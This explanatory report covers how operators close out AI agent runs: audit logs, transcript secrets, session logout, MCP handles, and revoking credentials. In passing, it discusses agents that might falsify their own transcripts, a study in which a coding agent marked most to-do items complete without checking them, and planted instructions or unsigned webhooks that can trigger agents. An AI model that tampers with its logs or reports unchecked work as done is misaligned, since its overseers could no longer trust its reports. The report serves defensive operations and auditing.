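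The strictest test used comparison rules fixed before the runs. The method caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Another test used a harness that reported a failing test to the model as passing, so the outside log of model traffic also contained the false result. The process log still held the test's real exit code, which exposed the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. The outside log took slightly more space than the records it checked, but the tasks lasted seven minutes at most, so the storage overhead may differ for runs of many hours.

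Few operators have such a logger today, but they can make a rougher comparison with the sources used to list what the run left behind. This works only if somebody checks that each tool call matches an outside entry and that each outside entry matches a tool call. Another IETF draft, on audit architecture, would make the comparison easier by having every participant in an interaction write its own audit record and pass along the context that links the records.

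The risk that an agent will rewrite its transcript is also a reason to copy the log out during the run. An export made at the end includes any changes the agent has already made. If the harness instead sends each event to a separate store as it happens, using an account that can add entries but not edit or delete them, the agent can at most falsify later entries.

### What one developer's transcripts contained

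A preserved transcript also contains sensitive material, and the Soei study gives an idea of how much. Khan and K S, who work at Intel, collected every transcript of VS Code's Copilot agent on Khan's workstation from 23 April to 5 October 2026. The 45 sessions held 102,233 records and 20,577 tool executions, all from real work. They ran a prototype that builds a separate, hash-chained event log from such transcripts.

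They searched for strings that look like credentials and found them in 1,326 records across 16 of the 45 sessions. Of these, 654 were messages from the agent, 628 were arguments to tools and only 44 were prompts from the developer. Agents repeated secrets and passed them into commands far more often than the developer typed them. Some of the matches may be harmless, since the search included anything that resembled a password assignment. But 208 closely matched known token formats, and these were repeats of just five distinct tokens.

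The study also looked at the 322 items that the agent marked as completed on its own to-do list after editing files for them. For 186 of these, or 57.8%, the transcript contains no check between the edit and the completion mark. The researchers counted any test, build, run of the edited script or look at the page in a browser as a check, even if it failed, but they could not see tests that the developer ran by hand outside the agent. They identified checks with a set of rules that Khan refined by inspecting samples, and earlier versions of the rules gave figures as high as 65.2%. In an audit record, a completion mark and the result of a check therefore belong in separate fields.

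The event log was 15.2 MB, a fifth the size of the 76.1 MB of transcripts. Verifying the whole chain took about a third of a second on one laptop core. The log contained none of the credential-like strings because the prototype discards prompts, messages, command text and tool output, and replaces file paths with hashes, before it writes anything.

All of this comes from one developer using one product in a job that involved testing computer hardware, and Khan and K S present the figures as a pilot. The proportions could be quite different in another team. The finding about secrets needs less caution, because finding live tokens in transcripts on even one ordinary workstation is a reason to protect transcripts in general.

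### How secrets get in, and what redaction costs

Secrets also enter the transcript through tool output, without anyone typing them. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a case from an audit of local session logs. An agent debugging an experiment listed the running processes with their full command lines, one of which contained an API key as the fallback value for a setting. The key became part of the transcript and went to the model provider again with each later turn. A scanner that looks for a simple assignment such as "api_key=" can miss a key written as a fallback value.

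Redacting sensitive values during a run can cause the agent to fail its task. When Xia and Park replaced every sensitive value with a generic label, success on 200 test tasks fell to 2.5% for all four models, compared with 93.5% to 100% when nothing was hidden. The models needed the format of the hidden values, such as a file's extension or the structure of a web address, to write working commands.

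SlotGuard replaces each file path with a placeholder that still looks like a path and each key with an invented one in the same format, then restores the real values on the local machine when a tool needs them. With SlotGuard, success ranged from 89.5% to 100%. It also hid all 852 credentials that the researchers had planted in synthetic test sessions, but Xia and Park do not promise that it will find every secret in real ones. The table that links placeholders to real values also remains after the run, and because it contains secrets, it needs the same protection as the transcript.

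Redacting after the run is simpler because the agent no longer needs the values, but the model provider has already received them, so redaction only limits who else sees them. It also changes the file, so the person closing the run should first hash the original, then record that the redacted copy derives from it. Without that record, a legitimate redaction looks the same as tampering. Any live secret found goes on the revocation list, even if the redaction removed it.

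### How much content to keep

An event log without content can record too little to explain a failure, the opposite problem from a full transcript. Suppose the bug-fixing agent ran a script that scheduled a job for the next morning, and the job deletes the wrong files. The event log would show when the agent ran a command and that it succeeded, but not the command, the script, or the web page or ticket that prompted it. If an attacker had planted an instruction in the ticket, an investigator could not discover it from the log.

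A stolen transcript is more useful to a thief than a stolen event log because it can contain source code, customers' data and working credentials. The log reveals when people worked, which tools they used and how often things failed, which may be embarrassing but does not give access to any system.

An auditor also cannot answer some of the six questions from an event log stripped of all content. Knowing what a person approved requires the arguments of the approved action, which Soei's prototype drops. For actions with outside consequences, a workable event log therefore keeps a few specific values, such as the recipient of an email, the commit in a push or the amount of a payment. It keeps only a hash of bulky material. Zhao advises keeping the fields needed to answer the question under audit and restricting who can read them.

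The usual compromise is to keep the full transcript for a short time, in encrypted storage that only a few named people can read, and to keep the event log for longer. The retention rules should set both periods. For each prompt, command and output, the event log holds a hash of the matching part of the transcript. While the transcript exists, anyone with access can use these hashes to confirm that it is the original. After the transcript is deleted, the event log still shows in outline what happened, and its chain can still be verified.

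Deleting a transcript leaves the chain intact only if the chain covers hashes of the content and not the content itself. Kodathala's gateway illustrates this by erasing a person's encrypted data but leaving the log's rows in place, so the chain stays unbroken. If the content is short or predictable, a thief could work it out by hashing likely passwords or file names until one matched. Adding a long random value to each item before hashing prevents this, provided the value is stored with the transcript and deleted with it.

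Encryption protects the data if a disk or backup is stolen, but not if someone takes over an account that can decrypt it. The key should therefore be out of reach of the agent, its sandbox and any later run. Letting the transcript expire also has a drawback under any storage design. If a problem surfaces afterwards, the investigator will know which actions took place but may never learn why the agent chose them.

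### Export before deletion

Hosted platforms often keep the transcript in the same object as the session, so a single clean-up command can destroy both. In Claude Managed Agents, according to Anthropic's documentation as of late November 2026, archiving a session blocks new events and preserves its history. Deleting a session also destroys its event history, which can then no longer be exported.

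Neither operation works on a running session, and archiving may end an open workflow, so any workflows should finish first. Vendors change these details, so the current documentation is worth checking before automating the step.

Archiving a session does not replace exporting it, because the history stays on the platform, where anyone with permission to delete sessions can still remove it. The history is stronger evidence than a transcript on the developer's machine, because Anthropic stores the log outside the sandbox where the agent's shell commands run. But it still comes from a single source and cannot show whether a push reached GitHub.

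A careful export of the bug-fixing run would go like this:

1. Copy the complete transcript, including those of any sub-agents. Tools that load only the recent part of a long history are unsuitable. In the Soei corpus, six of the 45 transcripts were larger than 2 MiB, and those six held nearly half of all the data.
2. Download the run's output files and save the process list and network log from the sandbox.
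3. Fetch the matching entries from GitHub, the ticket system and the identity provider. Their logs may expire on schedules of their own.
4. Hash each file, and send the list of hashes to a store that neither the agent nor the person closing the run can edit.
5. Open the exported copy from a different account, and compare its number of events and its last event with the original.
6. Archive the session, and leave deletion until somebody has decided what to do with its files.

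The fifth step catches failures such as a truncated download or a file encrypted with a key that nobody kept. These are probably more common than tampering and just as irreversible once the original is gone.

The transcript is finished at this point, but the event log should stay open. Kasselman and colleagues include revocations and their causes among the events to record, and the same reasoning applies to the other closing steps. When somebody closes a login, revokes a token or deletes a snapshot, the log should record the time, the person responsible and the system's response.

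## Closing sessions, jobs and triggers in connected systems

Sessions are easy to forget because they are held on other computers, which keep running after the agent stops. Deleting a sandbox also deletes the browser, database client or shell inside it, often before that program has closed its session. The connected system keeps its record of the login until somebody closes the session or a time limit runs out. The same thing happens when people close a browser tab without logging out. *Testing for logout functionality (OTG-SESS-006)*, a guide from the web security non-profit OWASP, advises websites to expect this and end such sessions automatically after a set time.

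Closing sessions comes next in the closing order, while the run's credentials still work.

### What logging out changes at the server

MDN's *Session management*, from a reference site for web developers, describes the most common design, in which the server stores the state of each login. Suppose that the bug-fixing agent had used a browser to log in to the ticket system:

1. The browser sends the username and password. The server checks them, creates a record of the session and generates a long random session ID.
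2. The server returns the ID in a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores for that site.
3. The browser attaches the cookie to each later request. The server looks up the ID, finds the record and accepts the request without asking for the password again.
4. If somebody deletes the cookie, or the whole sandbox, that browser can no longer send the ID. The server's record is unchanged, so a copy of the cookie in a snapshot or saved profile still opens the account.
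5. If the agent logs out instead, the server deletes its record. Every copy of the cookie then stops working, wherever it is.

A cookie's expiry date only controls when the browser discards its copy, so it can't replace the last step. *Session Management*, part of the digital identity rules from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends setting an expiry date but forbids services from relying on it to enforce a time limit.

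Logging out of a website does not always end the session. OWASP describes sites that give the browser a new cookie but leave the old session active, so restoring the old cookie restores the login. Other sites keep no record of sessions. They put the user's ID in an encrypted cookie and accept any valid copy of it, even after the user has logged out. OWASP tests for both faults by saving the cookie, logging out, restoring the cookie and requesting a page that requires a login. If the page loads, the login remains valid until a time limit expires or the site's administrator ends it.

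Single sign-on adds another session to close. If the agent reached the ticket system through the company's identity provider, logging out of the ticket system leaves the identity provider's session open, and the browser may be able to sign back in without a password. Logging out at the identity provider doesn't necessarily end the ticket system's session either. NIST treats the two sessions as independent, so each needs its own logout.

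A command such as "log out of all devices" in the account's settings can end the session even when nobody has the cookie any more. It will also log out the developer if the agent used the developer's account.

### Saved browser profiles

Many agent platforms save the browser's data so that the next run starts logged in. Browserbase, a company that rents out browsers for automated work, stores cookies and site data in a "Context", which it keeps until the customer deletes it. A website can still end the login earlier.

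Saved profiles remove a safeguard of ordinary browsers, which delete cookies that have no expiry date when the user closes the browser. Browserbase also backs up these cookies and restores them in the next session. NIST advises against keeping session secrets across a restart if anyone who has them can use them. It makes an exception for newer methods that require the browser to prove it holds a secret key, since a stolen cookie is useless without the key.

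To close a saved login, the user has to log out of the website from a browser that uses the profile, then delete the profile. People often just delete the profile. Deleting a Context prevents new browsers from starting with it, but the website's record of the login and any other copies remain. Browserbase's instructions for combining two Contexts copy the cookies into a third and leave the originals unchanged. Playwright, an open-source tool for controlling browsers, saves login state to a file, which its documentation warns could be used to impersonate the user.

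ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on a separate computer at OpenAI, has been able to sign in to websites since August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the model cannot see the password and ChatGPT does not store it, but the login stays available to later tasks until it expires or the user clears that site's data in the settings. The user can also take over the cloud browser and log out there, or use the site's own command for ending other sessions, although Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* says the user cannot sign the agent out from the website. It is safer to log out before clearing the data, since clearing cookies may remove only the browser's copy of the login.

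### Tool-server sessions under MCP

The advice for closing MCP connections changed in July 2026. Under the November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (2025), a server could assign a session ID, and a client that no longer needed the session was expected to send an HTTP DELETE request with that ID, which the server could refuse. Under the same version, servers should not treat a dropped connection as a cancelled request.

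The current version of the Model Context Protocol removes sessions and their IDs, according to its changelog (2026). An old-style DELETE request to close a session now returns an error, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol. On some servers, the request can succeed without closing anything. LangChain's *Terminate Session*, a page about one agent platform's interface, describes a call that has no effect because the server keeps no sessions.

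In *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, the proposal behind the change, Alexander (2026) argues that the old sessions rarely ended at a useful time. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, while most desktop programs kept one open until they exited. Servers behind load balancers never detected a closed connection, so they relied on expiry times to clean up sessions. In an automated survey that used a language model to classify 1,000 open-source servers, 90% did not refer to a session ID in their own code, and only 2.5% used one to store application state. For most servers, closing the session would probably have released very little.

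When a tool creates state that the server must keep between calls, it now returns an identifier called a handle. For example, a tool that opens a browser might return a "browser_id", which the model includes in its later calls. The browser can stay open after the connection ends, so closing it requires a call to the server's tool for destroying browsers. Alexander recommends that servers offer such a tool and another that lists what exists, but the protocol requires neither. The Agentic AI Foundation's migration advice makes the server operator responsible for expiry and cleanup.

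Cleanup typically fails because the agent has lost the handle, the identifier for the thing it should close. This can happen when a harness summarizes a long conversation to save space. The full transcript usually still contains the handle, so the person closing the run can search the exported copy for every call that created something. This search matters most for long tasks because the new version of the Model Context Protocol has no request for listing them. The protocol's blog explains that, without sessions, a server cannot safely tell which tasks a client should see.

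If a server has no login, anyone who finds a handle in the transcript can use it until it expires, so Alexander advises making handles on such servers long and random and limiting their lifetime. Servers with a login should check the caller's identity on every call. Clients that support both versions of MCP still use the old one with servers that have not migrated, and the DELETE request is still worth sending to those servers.

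Closing a session does not withdraw the user's permission for the client to connect. That permission belongs with the credentials. Removing the user from the company's directory may not withdraw it either, as Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection* warns about Elastic's agent tools.

### Database connections and open transactions

A forgotten database session can disrupt other people's work within minutes. Databases group changes into transactions, which take effect completely or not at all. If an agent changes rows in a shared test database and somebody stops the run before the agent commits the transaction, the database keeps those rows locked, and anyone else who tries to change them has to wait. In PostgreSQL, an open transaction also stops the server from removing old versions of rows, according to postgresqlco.nf's *idle_in_transaction_session_timeout*.

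The agent's client should commit or roll back the transaction and then disconnect. If the client is gone, a database administrator can end the session from the server. This discards the uncommitted changes, so the administrator should first check whether the run's result depended on them.

AWS's *Dead connection handling in PostgreSQL* explains why the server may not do this promptly by itself. With the default settings of Amazon's hosted PostgreSQL, the operating system tests a connection after five minutes of silence and gives up after two unanswered probes, 30 seconds apart, which takes about six minutes in total. Even then, PostgreSQL may not act until it next uses the connection, which during a long query may be after the query finishes. PostgreSQL 14 and later can check during the query, but only if an administrator enables this.

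These probes do nothing about a client that is still connected but has stopped sending queries. PostgreSQL has a separate time limit, also off by default, for sessions that sit idle inside a transaction. Zieschang (2018), in *insert function runs forever if connection is lost, keeping the table locked*, describes a case where a dead client's transaction stayed open with the limit off. Setting the limit to 6,000 milliseconds made the server remove the transaction after six seconds.

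### Remote shells, tunnels and preview links

Closing a remote shell does not always stop the commands started in it. In E2B's sandboxes, for example, a command or terminal keeps running when its connection drops, and a client can reconnect to it later by process ID. The agent's commands should therefore be stopped before the shell is closed, and the remote machine's process list will show whether both have ended.

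The remote machine may also keep a shell open after the sandbox disappears. An SSH server can test whether the client still answers, but this check is off by default, according to the how-to article *What are `ServerAliveInterval` and `ClientAliveInterval` in sshd_config?* Rackspace's *How to keep SSH sessions alive* suggests settings that make the server send a test message every five minutes and close the connection after two failures.

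A tunnel forwards traffic from a port on one machine to a port on another. An agent might open one to reach a private database or let a colleague try a test server. To close it, someone has to stop the program that opened it and confirm that the port at the far end no longer accepts connections. Killing only the connection may not be enough, because some tunnel programs reconnect automatically.

Preview links, which let colleagues open an application inside the sandbox, can restart a paused sandbox. If a customer has turned on E2B's auto-resume setting, any web request to the sandbox's address resumes it. A reviewer who clicks an old link in the pull request could restart the test server weeks later. A sandbox with a public link therefore needs to be killed, or at least have auto-resume turned off.

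### Jobs, webhooks and machines that keep working

Some of what a run leaves behind can act without anyone reconnecting. In the earlier example, a script scheduled a job for the next morning. If that job were on the sandbox's own schedule, it would disappear with the sandbox, but if the agent had created it on GitHub or at a cloud provider, it would still run. Such jobs often have their own credentials, so revoking the run's token may not stop them.

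A webhook is a web address that one system calls automatically to notify another that something has happened. An agent might register one to receive a message whenever a build finishes. Webhooks may also start the operator's own agents.

| Remnant | What happens if nobody closes it | Closing action | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled job | It starts again at the next due time | Disable it, save its definition, then delete it | An execution already in progress continues |
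| Webhook that sends events | The service keeps sending data to the old address | Delete the registration at the sending service | Somebody removes only the program that receives the data |
| Webhook that starts an agent | A request from outside can start the agent | Disable the trigger, then the agent | Somebody stops the current run but leaves the trigger active |
| Paid subscription or trial | It renews and charges the account | Cancel it with the provider and save the confirmation | Somebody deletes the software and assumes that this cancels the payment |
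| Cloud machine | Its programs keep running and the charges continue | Delete the machine, its disks and any reserved addresses | Somebody only stops the machine, and the storage charges continue |

The job due to run soonest should be stopped first. Disabling a job or trigger before deleting it leaves time to copy its definition, which may be the only explanation of its purpose, into the audit record. Stopping a job does not undo changes it has already made in a remote system, so repairing them is a separate task.

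### Dormant agents that outsiders can start

A study by Arrakis Security, a security vendor, suggests that companies often leave agents and their triggers switched on (reported in Pogorelec, 2026, *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*). Arrakis examined thousands of agents in its customers' production systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had no recorded run in the previous 60 days, and 44% had none in the previous 180 days.

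About a quarter of the dormant agents would start in response to an unsigned webhook from outside the organization. With a signed webhook, the sender adds a code that only someone with a shared secret can compute, and the receiver checks the code before acting. Without a signature, anyone who learns the address may be able to start the agent, which then acts with whatever credentials and connections it still has. Of all the agents in the study, 22.9% had at least one unsecured trigger, a broader category that also includes triggers that accept the same request twice.

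The 60-day figure probably overstates neglect, because some agents run only once a quarter. Even in regular use, these agents would look idle for about the last month of each cycle, so roughly a third of them would look idle at any moment. Quarterly schedules cannot explain agents that had not run for 180 days. The company has a commercial interest in alarming results, and its customers may not resemble other organizations. The study counted configured agents, so it does not show what share of runs leaves a trigger behind.

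The company's chief executive says that "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it." A practical response is to record an owner and an expected schedule for every trigger, and to disable any agent that misses two scheduled runs, re-enabling it only if its owner asks.

### Accounts on other people's services

An account that the agent opened on an outside service may leave no trace in the operator's systems except a confirmation email, and its security depends entirely on that service. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change the database of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The database exposed API keys for 1.5 million agents and thousands of private messages, some of which contained complete credentials for other services. The researchers could also change live posts, which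 other agents would then read as input.

Logging out would not have protected any of that data. The person closing the run has to delete the account, ask the service to delete its stored data, and add any credential the agent sent through the service to the revocation list. The mailbox the agent signed up with should stay open until this is finished, because the service may send its confirmation there.

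### Logout, idle timeouts and a session proxy

Explicit logout takes effect immediately and can leave other users' sessions open. It covers only the sessions on the list. A run that crashes may never reach the logout step, so the harness should log out from outside the sandbox, in a step that also runs after a failure. Logging out doesn't remove scheduled jobs or webhooks, and it doesn't end the session on websites that only replace the cookie.

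Idle timeouts at the connected system work even if the client has vanished. OWASP considers 15 minutes long enough for a banking site, while a wiki might allow an hour or more. But any request resets the timer, so a forgotten page that refreshes itself can keep a login open. OWASP's *Test Session Timeout (OTG-SESS-007)* points out that an attacker with a stolen session can do the same by sending occasional requests. An absolute time limit prevents this by ending the session however active it is. Both kinds of limit can interrupt legitimate work, for example when an agent waits two hours for a colleague's approval. The operator often cannot change them because the connected system sets them.

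A proxy can hold the agent's sessions. The agent sends each request to the proxy, which adds the login credentials and forwards it, so no usable cookie enters the sandbox or its snapshots. When the run ends, one command can close everything the proxy opened. That command does not close anything the agent opened without the proxy, such as a direct SSH connection or a new account. The sandbox's network rules can prevent this by blocking all traffic that bypasses the proxy.

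A proxy can also make an abandoned session look active. Database proxies often keep a pool of open connections for reuse, and the database gets no signal when the run using one of them ends. postgresqlco.nf advises caution about applying PostgreSQL's idle-session limit to such connections, because the proxy software may not handle an unexpected closure well. A proxy for websites has to log out at each site, since discarding its cookies would leave the sessions active on the servers. It is also a valuable target, because a break-in would expose the logins of every run.

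For most operators, the best starting point is to have the harness log out and to set an absolute time limit on sessions in case a crash prevents the logout. A proxy is worth the extra work when many runs use the same systems and the operator already controls the sandbox's network.

### When keeping a login is reasonable

Closing every login forces the next run to sign in again, which can take time and may need a person to enter a security code. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now supports browser profiles* (2026) says that reusing logins cuts browser session set-up from minutes to tens of seconds for customers that run hundreds or thousands of sessions a day. Saving two minutes on each of a thousand daily sessions would avoid about 33 hours of waiting a day. Browserbase's *How to keep a browser automation logged in across runs* adds that repeated logins trigger more of the checks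 websites use to block bots. Both companies sell saved profiles, but the delays they describe are plausible.

NIST supports part of this argument on security grounds. It prefers sessions to constant requests for credentials because people who tire of those requests look for workarounds. A developer tired of signing an agent in might paste the password into the prompt, where it would enter the transcript and reach the model provider. Keeping the session, with a time limit, would be safer.

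There is little reason to keep a login after a single task such as the bug fix, because no later run will use it. There is also little reason to keep one for a sensitive account. OpenAI advises ChatGPT agent users to clear the remote browser's data after sensitive sessions. For tasks that need no account, OpenAI's Atlas browser has a logged-out mode in which the agent uses none of the existing cookies.

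When runs repeat, a kept login should belong to a separate account with only the permissions the task needs, and the audit record should list the login's owner and end date. Browserbase recommends one profile for each site and login, mainly for speed, but this also lets operators close one login without disturbing the rest. Runs that only need to read the saved login can use the profile without saving changes to it. If several runs share a profile at the same time, as AWS allows, logging out after one could interrupt the others, so the logout has to wait until the last run finishes.

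## Revoking the credentials the run used

Closing a session leaves the credential that opened it valid, so anyone with a copy can start another session. To prevent this, someone must revoke the credential at the system that accepts it. The method depends on the kind of credential, and some kinds keep working for a while after a successful revocation.

### What ends each kind of credential

Many services issue credentials through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Suppose the bug-fixing agent uses OAuth to reach the ticket system. The developer clicks "Allow" on a consent screen, and the ticket system's authorization server records a grant, the developer's standing permission for that program. The server then issues an access token, which the harness sends with every request, and usually a refresh token, which the harness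 exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires.

An agent may also use non-OAuth credentials. A static API key is a fixed secret that normally works until somebody deletes it. An SSH key pair is a private key on the agent's side and a public key registered on the server. A cloud role session is a set of temporary credentials for acting under a role, a named set of permissions in a cloud account.

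| Credential | What ends it before it expires | What can still work afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | Revocation at the authorization server, if the service checks with that server | The refresh token and the grant, which can produce a new access token |
| Refresh token | Revocation at the authorization server | Access tokens already issued, until they expire |
| Consent grant | The user or an administrator withdraws the program's access | Access tokens that services accept without asking the authorization server |
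| Static API key | Somebody deletes or replaces it at the service | Other keys that the agent created with it |
| SSH key | Somebody removes the public key from the account or server | Shells that are already open |
| Cloud role session | An administrator denies its permissions | Machines, jobs and keys that the session created |

API keys and SSH keys need the most attention because they often have no expiry date. Anyone who holds an API key can use it, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised one.

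An SSH server checks the key when a client logs in, so removing the key blocks new logins but does not close open shells. One test task in *AuthorityLens* (2026) therefore requires that new logins with the revoked key fail, that its existing session stop working, and that a second, unrelated key still be accepted. An administrator who revoked the key by locking everybody out would fail the last condition.

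Cloud role sessions expire by themselves, but ending one early is awkward. In AWS, the usual method is a policy that denies every request from any of the role's sessions issued before a chosen time. This also interrupts other runs using the role, although they can request new sessions straight away.

### Why revoking an access token may not be enough

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines how a program asks an authorization server to cancel a token. When a program revokes a refresh token, a server that can revoke access tokens should also cancel all access tokens from the same grant. The server may leave the refresh token valid when a program revokes an access token, so a harness or thief that still has the refresh token can exchange it for a new access token. The program should therefore revoke the refresh token first, then any access token that is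 still valid.

Even a server that handles the request correctly may be unable to stop an access token at once. There are two common designs:

- The token is a reference to a record at the authorization server. Each time the agent presents it, the ticket system asks the authorization server what it permits. Once the server has cancelled the record, the next request fails.
- The token is self-contained. It lists the user, the permissions and the expiry time, and the authorization server has signed it. The ticket system checks the signature and the expiry time by itself. Revocation changes neither, so the token works until it expires.

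Services choose self-contained tokens so that they don't have to query another server on every request. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe two ways to limit how long such a token works after it is revoked. The authorization server can notify the services of each revocation, though their standard doesn't define how, or it can issue access tokens with short lifetimes. The person closing the run can seldom change which design a service uses, but the service's documentation may describe it.

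A server returns the success code 200 both for a token it has just revoked and for an invalid one, so a script that submits a truncated token from a redacted log may get a 200 while the real token remains active. A 503 means that the token still exists and the script should try again later. A server that cannot revoke access tokens returns an error, which the clean-up script should report.

A program that asks the server to revoke a token must identify itself, and the server refuses if it issued the token to a different program. A colleague who finds a stray token therefore can't get it revoked just by submitting it. Either the harness must make the request while it still has its client credentials, or the user must withdraw the grant in the account's settings.

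Withdrawing the grant is more thorough, but it can disconnect other runs that use the same program under the same account. Revoking one refresh token can have the same effect, because the standard allows servers to cancel the whole grant in response, and some do. Whoever automates revocation should first test it with two runs at once.

Revoking the original token may not revoke the tokens that the agent derived from it. OAuth has a procedure for exchanging one token for another, for example a narrower one for a sub-agent, but *ResidualAuth* (2026) notes that this procedure does not require the server to keep a link between the two. HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores and issues secrets, does keep such links. Revoking a token in Vault normally revokes its child tokens too, except for "orphan" tokens, which have no parent. The identity provider's list of issued tokens is the best place to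 look for tokens that revoking the original would miss.

### How long leftover access lasts

Leftover access can be measured as a length of time for each credential:

`leftover access = the earlier of expiry and effective revocation − end of the run`

If the credential stopped working before the run ended, there is no leftover access. Revocation takes effect when the systems that accept the credential start refusing it, which may be after the authorization server confirms the request.

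Suppose a run takes 2 minutes and receives a 60-minute token at its start. If nobody revokes the token, it remains usable for 58 minutes after the run. At 1,000 such runs a day, the average number of tokens that are valid but no longer needed is the number of runs per minute multiplied by the leftover minutes:

`1,000 ÷ 1,440 × 58 ≈ 40`

A thief who copied the tokens from every finished run would have about 40 working tokens at any moment. The next table repeats the calculation for other arrangements. The 15-minute case uses the shortest lifetime that AWS's Security Token Service allows for temporary credentials, which *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) gives as 900 seconds.

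| Arrangement | Leftover access per run | Unneeded credentials live at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, no revocation | 58 minutes | About 40 |
| 15-minute token, no revocation | 13 minutes | About 9 |
| 60-minute token, revocation effective 5 seconds after the run | 5 seconds | About 0.06 |
| 60-minute self-contained token, revoked but never checked with the issuer | 58 minutes | About 40 |
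| Separate 30-day refresh token for each run, no revocation | Almost 30 days | About 30,000 |

Shortening the token's lifetime from 60 to 15 minutes removes about three quarters of the leftover access, and revoking the token when the run ends removes nearly all of it. The two work best together, because a run that crashes may never revoke its token. If 1% of the runs fail to revoke a 60-minute token, an average of 0.4 unneeded tokens remain live. With 15-minute tokens, the average is 0.09.

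These are averages over a whole day. If all 1,000 runs happen within eight working hours, about 121 unneeded 60-minute tokens are live during most of that period. The count also doesn't reflect what each token permits, and forty tokens that can only read public tickets matter less than one that can delete a database.

How long a run leaves access exposed depends on its longest-lived credential. An operator who limits access tokens to 15 minutes but leaves a 30-day refresh token in the sandbox has left 30 days of access.

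### When a confirmed revocation has not taken effect

Large agent systems often place gateways between agents and their tools. A gateway checks whether the agent is allowed to make a call, and it may cache the result to avoid querying the identity server each time. It can then keep allowing calls after the agent's credentials have been revoked.

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when news of a revocation doesn't reach the gateways. They set up eight gateways and a Keycloak identity server on rented cloud machines. Two relay programs each passed revocations to four of the gateways. They then blocked the connection between one relay and its gateways.

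That relay still confirmed receiving the revocation and saved it to disk, but its four gateways never got it. Of 225 calls made after the revocation, 112 took effect, changing real files or database rows. The result was identical in all 30 rounds and again on a second set of machines. When the connection was working, no calls took effect.

The researchers set this proportion themselves by assigning 112 of the calls to the gateways they cut off, so it does not estimate how often revocations fail in practice. The experiment does show that half the system can still accept the old authority after a revocation is confirmed, even when a saved record backs the confirmation.

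Another test used an agent that chose its own calls while working on ten file and database tasks. When revocation reached the gateways, they denied all 31 calls the agent made afterwards. When the researchers blocked revocation from reaching them, the gateways allowed 344 calls, 145 of which changed something.

Liu and colleagues count a revocation as complete only when every gateway on a fixed list has confirmed the block and a separate check of the files and databases finds no new changes within a set period. Few operators have the equipment for this. A simpler test is to attempt a harmless read with the revoked credential through each gateway the run could have used, since one gateway may still accept the credential after another has refused it.

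### Where copies stay on disk

Until revocation takes effect, every copy of a credential is a way in. Some copies are in places where people seldom look.

The largest academic measurement covers agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills in a marketplace and searched their code and instructions, which left 3,156 candidates. They ran these in a sandbox with fake credentials placed in environment variables, configuration files and program arguments, and recorded where the credentials went. Three reviewers then examined the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously.

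They confirmed that 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, exposed credentials. Of these, 83 were malicious, and the rest exposed credentials through carelessness. Most of the latter (352) printed secrets to their output, which can put the secrets in the transcript. Some skills had more than one fault, so the groups overlap. The published files of 107 skills contained credentials, and 77 skills passed credentials insecurely, such as on a command line that other programs on the machine can read. Five left them in files such as shell histories and temporary files. One of these five wrote an unencrypted private signing key to a temporary directory that other users of the machine can normally read.

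The figures describe published skills, so they do not measure what share of agent runs leaves a secret behind. The initial search could also have missed credentials in unfamiliar formats. The study's finding about copies is more general. After the researchers reported the problem, developers removed credentials from their repositories, but more than 50 independent copies of those repositories still contained them, so only revoking the credentials could make them useless.

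Credentials can also remain in lists of approved commands. When a user chooses "allow always" for a shell command, Claude Code saves the exact command, including any API key in it, to a settings file in the project directory. The security company Lakera looked for this file in about 46,500 packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. According to Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys*, 428 packages contained the file, and 33 of those files, in 30 packages, contained credentials.

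That is one in thirteen of the published settings files but only about 0.06% of the packages. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* calls the credentials "live", but Lakera says only that they were present and does not report that anyone tested them. npm keeps published versions permanently, so Lakera advises treating a credential as compromised from the moment it is published.

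Configuration files for tool servers often hold keys in plain text. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, describes tests made shortly after MCP added OAuth support in March 2025. On macOS, every user of the machine could read the configuration file of Anthropic's Claude Desktop. A community-made server for the design program Figma saved the user's token to a file that other users could also read. Vendors may have changed these defaults since. Trail of Bits recommends keeping secrets in the operating system's encrypted store, such as the macOS keychain.

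Some harnesses keep API keys out of configuration files. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one that accepts keys only from environment variables and strips any it finds in a configuration file, so that developers do not publish them with their code. But commands normally inherit the environment of the program that starts them, and developers often load the variables from a ".env" file that remains in the project directory after the run.

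Searching the project and home directories for the first few characters of the key helps find leftover copies. Typing the whole key into a search command would add another copy to the shell history.

### How common long-lived keys are

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) reports that of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, 88% need credentials, 53% rely on static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% use OAuth. These often-cited figures come from an announcement by Astrix, which sells credential security. The announcement is based on the study *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025).

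The original is less precise than the later citation suggests. Skverer's team downloaded the README files (introductory documentation) of 5,205 code repositories and had a language model classify them. About 30% were not real servers, which leaves roughly 3,600. The team did not read the code or observe running servers. For 26.4% of the servers, the model found a mention of credentials but could not identify the kind. Skverer thinks the 88% figure is probably inaccurate.

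The broad conclusion is more reliable than the individual numbers. Even if every server in the unknown group used OAuth, OAuth's share would be about 35%, still well below the 53% with static keys. This assumes that the model classified the other servers correctly. The data are more than a year old, and a repository's documentation doesn't show how many people use the repository.

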